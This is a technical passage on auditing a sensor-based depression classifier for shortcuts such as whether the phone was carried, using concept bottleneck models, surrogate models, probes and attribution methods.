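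If the clinic's labels for "phone carried" were wrong on a random 20% of days, patients would appear to carry the phone on 74% of ordinary days (instead of 90%) and 38% of withdrawn days (instead of 30%). A rule based on these labels would be right on 680 days in 1,000 instead of 800. A rule based on the phone's step record is right on 755, so training would tend to favor the step record over the noisy nuisance concept, and the auditor would see a small weight on "phone carried".

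Labelling errors that depend on the patient's behaviour are worse. If the labelling method counts every motionless phone as left behind, it will mislabel quiet days more often than busy ones. The analysis would then attribute part of the effect of real inactivity to the "phone carried" concept, and the clinic might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses a shortcut.

### Labels that are nearly free

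The phone itself records the hour, the weekday, its model and the number of minutes without data. These labels take almost no effort to collect and contain few errors, apart from unusual cases such as a patient who changes time zone, so there is little reason to leave them out of an audit.

"Hours without data" has the same value whatever caused the gap. Battery and permission logs could distinguish some of the causes, but the clinic would need to decide in advance which ones to treat as separate concepts.

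### People and second sensors

The clinic could ask patients each evening whether they had carried the phone. This is the simplest way to learn whether the phone was in a bag or pocket, but people forget or skip the question, and their answers seldom give exact times.

Researchers can label sensor records by hand if they have more than one signal. Syed, Morseth and colleagues gave 583 adults one motion sensor for the hip and another for the chest that also recorded the heartbeat (*Evaluating the performance of raw and epoch non-wear algorithms using multiple accelerometers*, 2020). If the hip sensor was still while the chest sensor moved, the person had taken the hip sensor off. If both were still but there was a heartbeat, the researchers inferred that the person was resting with both on. They labelled 912 still periods from 250 people this way, then trained a classifier to label the rest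 and checked its output by eye.

A watch could do the same for the clinic's phones. Baroudi, Zernicke and colleagues (2025), in *Using Wear Time for the Analysis of Consumer-Grade Wearables' Data*, calculate a Fitbit's wear time as the minutes with a heart rate divided by the total minutes, so 1,152 minutes in a day count as 80%. If the watch registers a heart rate and the wrist moves as in walking while the phone lies still, the patient isn't carrying the phone. But when the wrist is still too, the phone could be in a pocket or on a table. Syed and colleagues could reasonably assume that a resting person still had the hip sensor on, because it was on a belt. Phones aren't strapped to the body like that, so the clinic should label these periods "unknown".

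The watch labels will also have gaps, probably more of them on withdrawn days, since people with depression wear their devices less. These gaps should be left as missing values, because recording them as "phone not carried" would make the concept partly a measure of how long the watch was worn.

Baroudi and colleagues' results suggest that choosing behaviour concepts that depend less on wear could also reduce the problem. Among young cancer patients, the average daily step count changed by almost 2,000 when the researchers kept only days with at least 80% wear. Average heart rate changed by at most 3 beats a minute in any of the study's six groups. A concept such as "heart rate while walking" can't replace the amount of walking, but gaps in wear would probably affect it less.

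### Non-wear algorithms

Researchers often have only one sensor, so they use rules to infer from its readings when it was not being worn. Syed and colleagues tested four such rules against their two-sensor labels. In the table, precision is the share of minutes flagged as unworn that were actually unworn, and recall is the share of unworn minutes that the rule flagged.

| Rule | What counts as unworn | Precision | Recall |
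|---|---|---|---|
| Hecht | Hardly any movement in the surrounding 20 minutes on each side | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| Troiano | At least 60 minutes without movement, apart from brief blips | 5.2% | 83.8% |
| Choi | At least 90 minutes without movement, with stricter limits on blips | 19.2% | 76.1% |
| van Hees | 30 minutes with almost no variation in the raw signal | 90% | 75.9% |

The low precision is partly due to how seldom these volunteers took the sensor off, which was for 1.7% of the recorded time. The Troiano rule flagged about 27% of the time, much of it presumably sleep. (Its designers had asked people to remove the sensor at night, so they had no need to recognise sleep.)

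Skovgaard, Roswall and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability and performance of methods to detect non-wear with free-living accelerometer recordings*, got much better results from a simple 60-minute rule in children and adolescents. For non-wear periods longer than an hour, the rule had an F1 score above 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Young people sit still less than older adults, and these participants also had the sensor off for much longer. For non-wear periods under an hour, the rule detected none, and the best method scored between 0.72 and 0.79, but it also used skin temperature, which phones don't measure. A rule's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work for inactive patients, the ones the clinic cares about.

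Agreement between algorithms is weak evidence that they are right. In a year-long study of wrist sensors, *A standardized workflow for long-term longitudinal actigraphy data processing*, three algorithms agreed about 92% of the time, but agreement fell to 79% when the researchers included a separate wear sensor. The algorithms all rely on stillness, so they can all make the same mistake. Wear sensors can also be wrong. Syed and colleagues cite a study in which a skin-contact sensor misclassified 17.8% of worn time. Adjusting a rule for each person may help, but it takes work. *NiMBaLWear analytics pipeline for wearable sensors* reports that 34 of 81 participants needed custom settings, usually because of overnight errors.

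An auditor should also check the algorithm's inputs. *Validation and optimisation of wearable accelerometer data pre-processing for digital measure implementation* notes that some methods use the time of day, and Skovgaard and colleagues gave their full model both the time and the weekday. These inputs may improve accuracy, but the resulting "device worn" label partly reflects when the data were recorded, so the auditor would struggle to separate two rivals that the list was meant to keep apart.

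### Pocket, bag or desk

Where the patient carries the phone is harder to label than whether the phone is moving. *Load Position Estimation Method for Wearable Devices* summarises earlier attempts to recognise placements such as a hand, a pocket or a backpack, which reached accuracies of about 72% to 93%. The studies were small (two had 10 and 15 participants), and much of the data came from people who were walking or running. Motion data can't distinguish a phone on a desk from one in a bag on the floor, because neither is moving. Light and proximity sensors could help, since a bag is dark inside.

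Errors in the phone placement labels would matter because placement affects other measurements. *Placement-Dependent Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Sensor Application* found that the accuracy of the phone's own activity labels varied with placement and software, so those labels are a poor source for the concept "walked at least 30 minutes". Women and men also tend to carry their phones in different places, so if the clinic leaves sex off its list of concepts, the weight on "phone in a bag" could partly reflect other differences between women and men.

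### Labels from language and vision-language models

A large language model can label thousands of days for little money if someone first converts the sensor data into text. Wang, Azimi and colleagues used summary tables for this, and gave more weight to labels on which three runs of the model agreed. Agreement shows that the labels are stable, but the model can make the same mistake in every run. *SensorLM* (2025) used an automatic pipeline to write descriptions of 59 million hours of wearable data from over 103,000 people, so converting sensor data into text is feasible at a large scale.

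The best evidence on the quality of machine-generated concept labels comes from images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three vision-language models with the reference labels in three datasets. Quality varied widely between datasets. On birds, the best model had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. On celebrity faces, the best figures were 69% and 67%, and on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, no model had a precision above 32%. Debole and colleagues suggest that the pictures of shapes were too unlike the models' training data, since the models had surely learned the concepts of red and round.

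They then trained CBMs on labels of this kind. On the faces, these CBMs all predicted the celebrity's gender with an F1 of at least 0.95, as good as a CBM trained on human labels. But they predicted the concepts poorly. Their average area under the curve (AUC), for which 1 is perfect and guessing normally gives about 0.5, was between 0.32 and 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the CBM trained on human labels.

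Debole and colleagues left larger models for future work. Today's models are much stronger, so the same test would probably give better results now, but a stronger model wouldn't solve the clinic's main problem, which is that the phone's data doesn't include walks taken without the phone. In the running example, the patient took such walks on 175 days. A language model that reads only the phone's data will probably label those days "did not walk", and a concept predictor trained on those labels could match them perfectly and still be wrong on all 175 days. The label for a behaviour concept therefore has to come from something that was with the patient.

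### Concepts discovered from the data

Another approach is to let an algorithm find recurring patterns and name them afterwards. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a system that learns typical patterns from recordings without any concept labels. Some methods also have a completeness guarantee. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) proved that if the discovered concepts allow a good reconstruction of a network's internal representation, they can fall short of reproducing its output by only a limited amount.

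Concept discovery could help an audit by finding a confounder nobody had listed, but whoever names the pattern it finds is guessing. A long flat stretch in the motion data, for example, could be sleep, a phone left on a desk or a film at the cinema. It seems best to treat a discovered pattern as a suggestion and compare it with a second sensor or with patients' answers before putting its name in the bottleneck.

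### A concept table for the clinic

The clinic might end up with the following list.

| Concept | Type | Label source | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked at least 30 minutes | Behaviour | Watch or thigh sensor | No label when the patient takes it off |
| Sat or lay down for most of the day | Behaviour | Thigh sensor | Same |
| Phone carried | Nuisance | Wrist movement compared with phone movement, with heart rate to confirm that the watch is on | Unknown when both are still |
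| Phone in a bag | Nuisance | Evening question | Forgetting and skipped answers |
| Weekend | Nuisance | Phone's clock | Very few |
| Hours without data | Nuisance | Count of empty minutes | Cause unknown |
| Phone model | Nuisance | Phone's system information | Very few |

Only some patients need to wear the extra sensors. Syed and colleagues drew their participants from a study in which 6,333 people wore the hip sensor, and asked 698 of them to wear the second one for at least a day. The clinic could do something similar, but it needs to label enough days on which patients walked without the phone, because on those days the phone's record and the patient's behaviour disagree. A random sample of 100 days would include about 17 such days, of which 14 would be withdrawn days and only 3 or 4 ordinary days. That is probably too few to train or test a concept predictor, so it would make sense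 to label several hundred days or to ask some patients to leave the phone at home.

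## Building the bottleneck, from scratch or around an existing classifier

Once the clinic has concept labels, it can train a CBM and use that as its classifier. If it already has a classifier, it can build a bottleneck around that one instead. Starting from scratch makes the audit simpler, because the model the auditor examines is the one the clinic will use.

### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept predictor g and the label predictor f. Let x_i be the sensor data for day i, c_i the true concept values and y_i the true label. The loss L_C measures how far the concept scores are from c_i, and L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from y_i.

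*Independent training* fits f to the true concept values, so f never encounters g's mistakes while it is learning:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x_i), c_i), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c_i), y_i).

*Sequential training* fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to the scores that g produces:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i).

*Joint training* fits both parts at once, with a weight λ that sets how much the concepts count:

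f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ L_C(g(x_i), c_i)].

As λ approaches 0, joint training turns into the training of an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds, with these results:

| Training | X-rays: typical error in the grade | X-rays: typical error in the concepts | Birds: species wrong | Birds: attributes wrong |
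|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | n/a | 17.5% | n/a |

These networks date from 2020, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the schemes. The schemes hardly differed on the x-rays, but on the birds, joint training closed most of the gap to the ordinary network. The sequential model matched the ordinary network on x-rays with about a quarter of the training data, which is encouraging for a clinic with few labelled days.

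The choice of training scheme affects what the weights in f mean for an audit. Suppose the clinic's bottleneck contains only "walked at least 30 minutes", and g computes the score from the phone's steps. With independent training, f learns from the watch labels that the odds of withdrawal are 3.5 times as high on days without a walk (300 withdrawn days to 150 others) as on days with one (200 to 350). With sequential training, f learns from the phone-based score, and the odds are 12.5 times as high on days scored as having no walk (440 to 185, against 60 to 315). Random errors in the score would have lowered the ratio, so the increase suggests that the score contains information about withdrawal unrelated to walking. If the clinic adds an accurate "phone carried" score, the ratio for walking returns to 3.5 and phone-carrying gets a large ratio.

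It therefore makes sense to train f both ways and compare the weights. This costs little because g is the same in both cases.

Independent training also has a weakness, because f learns from cleaner values than it will receive in use. In the running example, with both concepts on the list, f learns that 93% of days when the patient neither carried the phone nor walked are withdrawn. But g gives a low walking score on every day the patient left the phone behind, so f assigns all 400 of those days a 93% probability of being withdrawn, although only 87.5% of them are.

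Joint training is the riskiest choice for an audit because the label loss can reshape the concept scores, which encourages leakage. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse, so the scores no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after. An auditor has little reason to accept this risk, though the clinic might accept it for a few points of accuracy in its final product.

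### The form of the scores and of the label predictor

A concept score can be soft, such as a probability of 0.8 that the patient carried the phone, or hard, meaning yes or no. Soft scores usually give higher accuracy, but they leave more room for information unrelated to the concept. Seven yes/no concepts allow only 128 combinations, whereas a single continuous score can take any number of values. *AnyBottle* reports that a set of hard concepts usually has to be larger to match the accuracy of soft ones.

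Soft scores also complicate concept interventions, in which the auditor replaces a score by hand. The sequential and joint bird models passed f logits, which have no upper or lower limits, so no number obviously meant "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they passed probabilities to f instead, the joint model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but interventions worked better.

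Hard scores don't fix a confounded proxy concept. Whether the phone recorded a 30-minute walk is already a yes/no value, and this value raised the ratio to 12.5.

The label predictor f can be linear or non-linear. A linear f gives each concept one weight that applies to every day, so the auditor can read it directly. But it can't learn that "sat or lay down for most of the day" should count for less when the phone was on a desk. A non-linear f can learn this, but it has no single weight per concept for the auditor to read. Interventions still work with a non-linear f. In the x-ray experiments, they worked better with a small non-linear network than with a linear f, although the two had similar accuracy before intervention. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. The clinic could start with a linear f and add a few named interactions, such as "sat for most of the day" combined with "phone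 carried", if they noticeably improve accuracy.

### Side channels and controlled residuals

Some developers add a direct connection from input to label, called a side channel, to make up for missing concepts. Doing without one can reduce performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a leftover term. Removing the leftover term forced everything through the concepts, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31, and the developers kept the term.

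A side channel undermines an audit because it can let the prediction depend on phone-carrying without going through the concept scores. If the auditor changes "phone carried" from no to yes, the channel still receives data from a motionless phone and may keep the prediction at "withdrawn". The auditor sees little change and wrongly concludes that the model doesn't depend on the phone. In the extreme case, a network predicts the concepts only as an extra task. Such a network had the lowest error on the birds (16.2%), but editing its concept outputs has no effect on the label.

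Several researchers have tried to limit the channel while keeping the extra accuracy. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes known relevant concepts, unknown relevant concepts and shortcuts. Its simpler method trains a CBM on the known concepts, freezes it, and then trains a second model on the input to predict the CBM's errors. If a shortcut matches the known concepts perfectly in the training data, the second model gains no accuracy by learning it, because the CBM already captures its predictive value. But if the shortcut also correlates with the unknown concepts, the second model can learn it. For instance, poor sleep might be a sign of withdrawal that the clinic's list omits, and tired patients might forget their phones.

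Their other method trains both routes together and penalises the channel more heavily. With θ_c for the weights on the known concepts and θ_x for those on the channel, the penalty is

J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²).

The penalty for a single weight of 1 is 1 if the weight is on a known concept and 2 if it is on the channel. The developers choose the strongest penalty that doesn't make the model significantly less accurate than an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues report that both methods reduced reliance on shortcuts in two real datasets.

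The mathematical argument assumes that the shortcut doesn't affect the known concepts, and that it adds no information about the label once those concepts are known. The clinic's data would violate both assumptions. Carrying the phone affects any walking score based on the phone's step count. It also adds information about withdrawal even when the walking labels are perfect, because 16% of the days with a walk are withdrawn when the patient carried the phone, compared with 80% when the patient didn't. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can test these assumptions without knowing the shortcut. An auditor who has labelled phone-carrying can test the second, and should do so before trusting such a residual.

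More recent work tries to make the residual respond to interventions. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the concept scores and residual values as jointly normal variables. If someone changes one concept score, each residual value shifts on average by

(covariance with the concept / variance of the concept) × the change in the score.

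The models are also trained to predict well after people have corrected the concepts. In tests using 22 of 112 bird concepts and 9 of 85 animal concepts, they predicted better than competing designs and still responded to corrections.

This helps someone correct a model's mistakes but makes an audit harder to interpret. In the running example, patients carry the phone on 68% of days with a walk and 50% of days without one. Changing "walked" from no to yes would therefore also shift any information about phone-carrying in the residual, so the auditor couldn't attribute the whole change in the prediction to walking.

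Running the audit without a side channel is safest. The clinic can still train a second version with a side channel and compare the two accuracies to further check whether the concept list is complete.

### Adding a bottleneck to an existing network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a trained network into a CBM. They freeze the network and take its embedding, the list of numbers that one of its late layers computes for each input. For each concept, they collect examples with and without it (50 pairs in their experiments) and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary is the concept activation vector, v. The concept score for a new input is

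score = (embedding · v) / ‖v‖².

The final step is to train a sparse linear label predictor on these scores. The examples used to find the vectors can come from a different dataset, so the original training data need no concept labels.

Performance depended heavily on the concepts. For skin lesions, a bottleneck with eight concepts had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. For photographs in 100 categories, a bottleneck with 170 concepts lowered accuracy from 70% to 52%.

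The last step fits the label predictor to the true labels rather than to the original network's predictions. This produces a new classifier built on the original's embedding. It may rely on walking more or less than the original did, and its weights describe only its own behaviour.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid version, which recovers most of the lost accuracy by adding a side channel from the embedding. In ten tests, every training picture of some category also contained a particular object (a dog with every table, for example), but none of the test pictures did. Removing the weight on the object and rescaling the others raised accuracy by 9 points in the plain version and 6 points in the hybrid. The researchers suggest that information about the object remained in the side channel. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in a second experiment, the two versions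 gained almost equally, so the harm from the channel seems to vary.

A post-hoc bottleneck can also be accurate when its concept scores are meaningless, as with the models Tapli and colleagues built on nonsense concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) exposes such failures by replacing the trained label predictor with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for turning true concepts into labels. Each picture in the test showed one of 36 kinds of shape. When the concept vectors came from pictures that looked very different from these, the trained predictor was right every time and the fixed one 21% of the time. When the concept labels came from a vision model that often missed the concepts, the trained predictor was still right every time, but the fixed one was right only 4% of the time, barely above chance.

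Randomly flipping a quarter of correct concept labels did little damage because the errors mostly averaged out, but errors that followed a pattern in the data did not average out. A clinic might have similar trouble if it learned a vector for "phone carried" from staff walking around a laboratory and then applied it to patients at home.

### Training a bottleneck to imitate the classifier

To learn about its existing classifier, the clinic should train the bottleneck on that classifier's outputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the simpler model a surrogate and the original a teacher. The clinic could proceed as follows, where h is the original classifier.

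1. Run h on as many days as possible and save its probabilities. These days don't need withdrawal labels.
2. Train g on the days that have concept labels, then freeze it.
3. Train f to reproduce the original's answers from the concept scores, by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), h(x_i)).
4. Compare the answers of f(g(x)) and h(x) on days from patients who weren't in the training data.

This works even if the clinic bought the classifier and can see only its outputs.

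*AnyBottle* (October 2026) uses the original classifier to choose the concepts. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks embeddings into thousands of recurring patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. In each round, it fits the patterns chosen so far to the original's outputs and finds the inputs with the largest remaining error. It then looks for parts of those inputs that affect the original but not the bottleneck, and adds the pattern that best accounts for the error. People or software name the patterns only after selection is complete.

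The researchers tested the method on six image datasets and two text datasets, but no sensor data. On most of the image datasets, the bottleneck was as accurate as the original model. On news articles, a bottleneck with about 94 concepts reached 90% accuracy, the same as a linear model that used more than 31,000 patterns.

The method chooses concepts only to reduce disagreement with the original classifier, so the paper warns that it may reproduce a shortcut without exposing it. The paper also predicts that a short list of concepts will make shortcuts easier for people to spot, which is plausible only if the concept names are accurate. The method also can't select a pattern that the autoencoder never learned.

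### How closely the imitation agrees with the original

Findings from an imitation may not hold for the original classifier, so the audit has to report how often the two models assign the same label, not just whether their accuracy is similar. Suppose the clinic's classifier labels a day withdrawn whenever the patient left the phone behind. An auditor who doesn't know this trains an imitation whose only concept is "walked at least 30 minutes", again scored from the phone's step count. The imitation labels a day withdrawn whenever the walking score is low.

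| Kind of day | Days | Original | Imitation | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone carried, walked | 375 | Not withdrawn | Not withdrawn | 100% |
| Phone carried, did not walk | 225 | Not withdrawn | Withdrawn | 0% |
| Phone left behind, walked | 175 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | 100% |
| Phone left behind, did not walk | 225 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | 100% |

The original is right on 80% of days and the imitation on 75.5%, yet they disagree on 22.5% of days. They disagree only on days when the patient carried the phone but didn't walk. On days when the patient walked without the phone, they always agree, but only because the walking score is always wrong on those days. The clinic should report agreement separately for each kind of day, along with the accuracy of the concept scores. It will need the watch labels to sort the days.

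Published work on bottlenecks often reports only the gap in accuracy between the bottleneck and the original classifier. *AnyBottle* uses this as its main measure, and its final training step fits the label predictor to the true labels. In one test on medical abstracts, the bottleneck was 16 points more accurate than the weak classifier that guided it. That is good for someone who wants a classifier, but the two models must have disagreed on at least 16% of cases, averaged over the categories. An auditor should skip the final training step or replace the true labels with the original's outputs.

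Even close agreement between two models' predictions doesn't prove that they use the input in the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models from four families on four classification tasks and found that models with similar predictions could still differ sharply in which parts of the input caused those predictions. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple imitations of a network could match it closely but miss the small part of its behaviour that made it better than simpler models. In several cases the imitations predicted the real outcome less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

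A careful report might say that the bottleneck agrees with the clinic's classifier on 95% of days, and on at least 90% of each kind of day, and that the bottleneck depends mainly on "phone carried". This would be good evidence that the classifier depends on phone-carrying too, which the clinic could confirm by changing the data it feeds to the classifier. If agreement is much lower, the days on which the models disagree are worth examining, since the classifier may be using something that isn't on the list.

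### Probes, concept vectors and attribution maps

An auditor can also examine an existing network without building a second classifier, by using a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the network's internal values. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, linear probes on ordinary networks got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On the x-rays, the typical concept error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottleneck models. If a probe can predict phone-carrying, the network contains information about it but may not use that information for its prediction.

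TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) comes closer to measuring whether the network uses a concept. It shifts the network's internal values slightly in the direction of the concept and records how often this raises the score for a given category. The auditor still needs labelled examples of the concept, but not a bottleneck. But the direction for "phone carried" may partly overlap with the one for "walked", so it is hard to change one without the other.

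Feature attribution methods need no concepts. They score each part of the input by its influence on the prediction, and the scores are often shown as a map over a picture. For the clinic's data, the scores might be highest for the hours from noon to six. The auditor would then have to work out whether those hours mattered because the patient was still or because the phone was on a table.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one category. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to pictures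 from other categories changed the prediction to that category more than 85% of the time. They also trained clean networks for comparison, in which the signal changed the prediction this way less than 10% of the time.

Attribution maps did fairly well when the researchers knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it. Maps from networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from the clean networks also scored between 0.41 and 0.81, so the methods often highlighted a tag that the network did not use. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

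To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on pictures without it. The similarity between their maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that the maps would not alert the user. This seems a little too pessimistic about the three methods with lower scores, since the paper's own rule of thumb treats a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, and the maps must have looked different. In practice, though, an auditor has no clean version of the network to compare it with.

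When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, but missed the blur. When the signal wasn't among the concepts tested, the results for the other concepts didn't show that anything was wrong. A CBM has much the same problem if its concept list omits the confounder.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible spurious signals, no group clearly rejected the faulty models, whichever explanation it saw. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV results did, giving a median rating of 2 out of 5 compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. Naming the suspected signal in advance evidently mattered, which supports listing rivals before the audit. They caution that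 the findings may not carry over to time series. If the findings do carry over, phone-carrying seems more like the blur than the tag, because it affects hours of data and doesn't appear as a distinct object.

Later work is somewhat more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some of them may reveal unknown spurious correlations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses a statistical test over a whole dataset instead of inspecting single maps. The test divides each picture into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the rankings across three models. A similar test might work for sensor data if each block were an hour of the day.

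Only a few methods deal with time series. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) detects shortcuts that occur at particular points in a series by measuring how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. This might catch a brief glitch whenever one model of phone starts recording, but it is less suited to a shortcut that persists, such as a phone lying on a desk all afternoon.

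In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use attribution to isolate the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models describe these sounds, and a language model finds recurring themes in the descriptions for people to review. On recordings with known correlations, the method reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause. The clinic could use a similar method to find candidates for its list of nuisance concepts, then check them against the watch data.

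## Checking that each concept score measures what its name says

A weight in the label predictor f is only as informative as the concept score it applies to. Developers name the concepts, but training only pushes the concept predictor g to match the concept labels. If the confounder helps predict those labels, g can use it as evidence for the concept, and the score becomes a confounded proxy concept.

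### How phone-carrying gets into the walking score

Sometimes the input contains good evidence for a concept, but g relies on something that usually accompanies it and is easier to detect. In other cases the evidence is missing and g has to guess, which is the clinic's problem. Of the 400 days without the phone, patients walked on 175 and didn't on 225, so the best guess for any of them is "did not walk". Even if g learned from perfect watch labels, the most accurate yes/no score it could compute from the phone would be

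R = A and D,

which is 1 only if the patient walked (A = 1) and carried the phone (D = 1). A soft score would be about 0.44 on all 400 days, which would make it even easier for f to pick out the days without the phone.

R agrees with true walking on 82.5% of the 1,000 days. All 175 errors are walks without the phone, and 140 of them fall on withdrawn days. R is right on 93% of ordinary days but only 72% of withdrawn days, and f can exploit the difference.

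If f is a logistic regression with this score as its only input, the size of the weight is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio for withdrawal. The odds ratios of about 12.5 for the phone-based score and 3.5 for true walking therefore give weights of about 2.52 and 1.25.

About half of the weight on R comes from phone-carrying, but all of it appears beside the name "walked at least 30 minutes". The auditor would probably find the 2.52 reassuring, since the clinic claims to measure activity.

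### Why high average accuracy doesn't rule this out

Developers often report concept accuracy as an average over all the concepts. If the other six concepts on the clinic's list were 97% accurate, the average would be about 95%, which would give developers no reason to check the walking concept.

Even a high figure for a single concept can mislead, because the test data usually contain the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, generated pictures of simple 3D objects and controlled how often a ring and a many-faceted ball appeared together. When the two always appeared together in training, the model was 99.5% accurate on the ring and 43.1% accurate on the ball in new pictures without the correlation. It had apparently learned to recognise the ring and used it to predict both. In a milder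 case, with a correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, a test set with the same correlation did not reveal the fault.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on how accurate such a proxy can be. Suppose g already recognises s other concepts perfectly. Each has a value that occurs at least a fraction β of the time, and when it occurs, it predicts the remaining concept correctly with probability at least 1 − α. Some predictor can then get the remaining concept from the others alone, with an error of at most

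α + (1 − β)^s.

With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, this is about 8%. A score could therefore be 92% accurate without using any direct evidence for its concept. (The second term is the chance that none of the helpful values occurs, so the formula treats them as independent, which real concepts seldom are.)

A clinic that looks only for strongly correlated concepts can miss such problems, because a weak correlation doesn't prevent them when the evidence is missing. In the running example, the correlation between walking and carrying the phone is only 0.18, yet R misses every walk without the phone. In the experiment with the ring and the ball, by contrast, accuracy dropped only at correlations of about 0.9 or more when training data were plentiful.

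The way people assign the concept labels can also inflate accuracy. The usual version of the bird dataset gives every photograph of a species the same 112 attributes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model that recognises the species can get all the attributes right without examining any of them. Annotators who judged each photograph separately agreed with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, but some arises because a leg or tail is out of view. A model that matches 97% of the species-level labels must therefore be predicting many attributes that aren't visible. The clinic would create the same problem if it labelled each patient once as a walker or non-walker and copied the label to every day, because g could then score well by identifying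 the patient.

### Measuring accuracy at each level of the confounder

The simplest check is to split the test days by the suspected confounder and measure each concept in each group. For the walking score R, the result would be as follows.

| | Phone carried | Phone left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 600 | 400 |
| Score agrees with true walking | 100% | 56% |
| Walks detected | 375 of 375 | 0 of 175 |
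| Days without a walk scored correctly | 225 of 225 | 225 of 225 |

The number of walks detected matters more than accuracy. If patients had walked on only 40 of the 400 days without the phone, accuracy in that column would have been 90%, even though the score would still have detected none of the walks.

A random sample of 100 days includes about 17 walks without the phone. That is enough to detect a complete failure, because if g missed all 17, its true detection rate would very probably be below 20%. But it is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If g detected 12 of the 17, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 90%.

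The clinic should repeat the comparison for weekdays and weekends, for each phone model, and for each of the other rivals on its list. It should also run the check in reverse for the nuisance concepts, for example by measuring the accuracy of "phone carried" separately on active and inactive days.

### Testing on rare combinations

Heidemann and colleagues propose a similar test for any pair of concepts. They compare accuracy on examples where both concepts are present or both absent with accuracy on examples where only one is present. If g has learned the concepts separately, accuracy should be similar in both groups. The test uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on examples with the concept and on examples without it. For R, balanced accuracy is 100% on days when walking and carrying agree and 50%, no better than guessing, on days when they differ.

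On real bird photographs, the gaps between these figures were largest for pairs of concepts with correlations close to 1 or −1. But strongly correlated concepts seldom appear apart, so there may be too few examples to test. In the traffic-sign data, the comparison was possible for only 18 of 903 pairs. The test can also point to the wrong concept. For the digits 1 and 2 on speed-limit signs, it suggested that the model had learned 1 well and 2 less well. But erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed either score, while erasing the 2 changed both.

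If the rare combinations are missing from the data, researchers can create them. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of birds, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. The pictures cover 33 species and 768 pairings of a species with a new attribute. For each pairing, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model was most confident of the new attribute. People then checked samples and discarded unreliable pairings.

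They tested several kinds of CBM trained on real photographs. One, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score.

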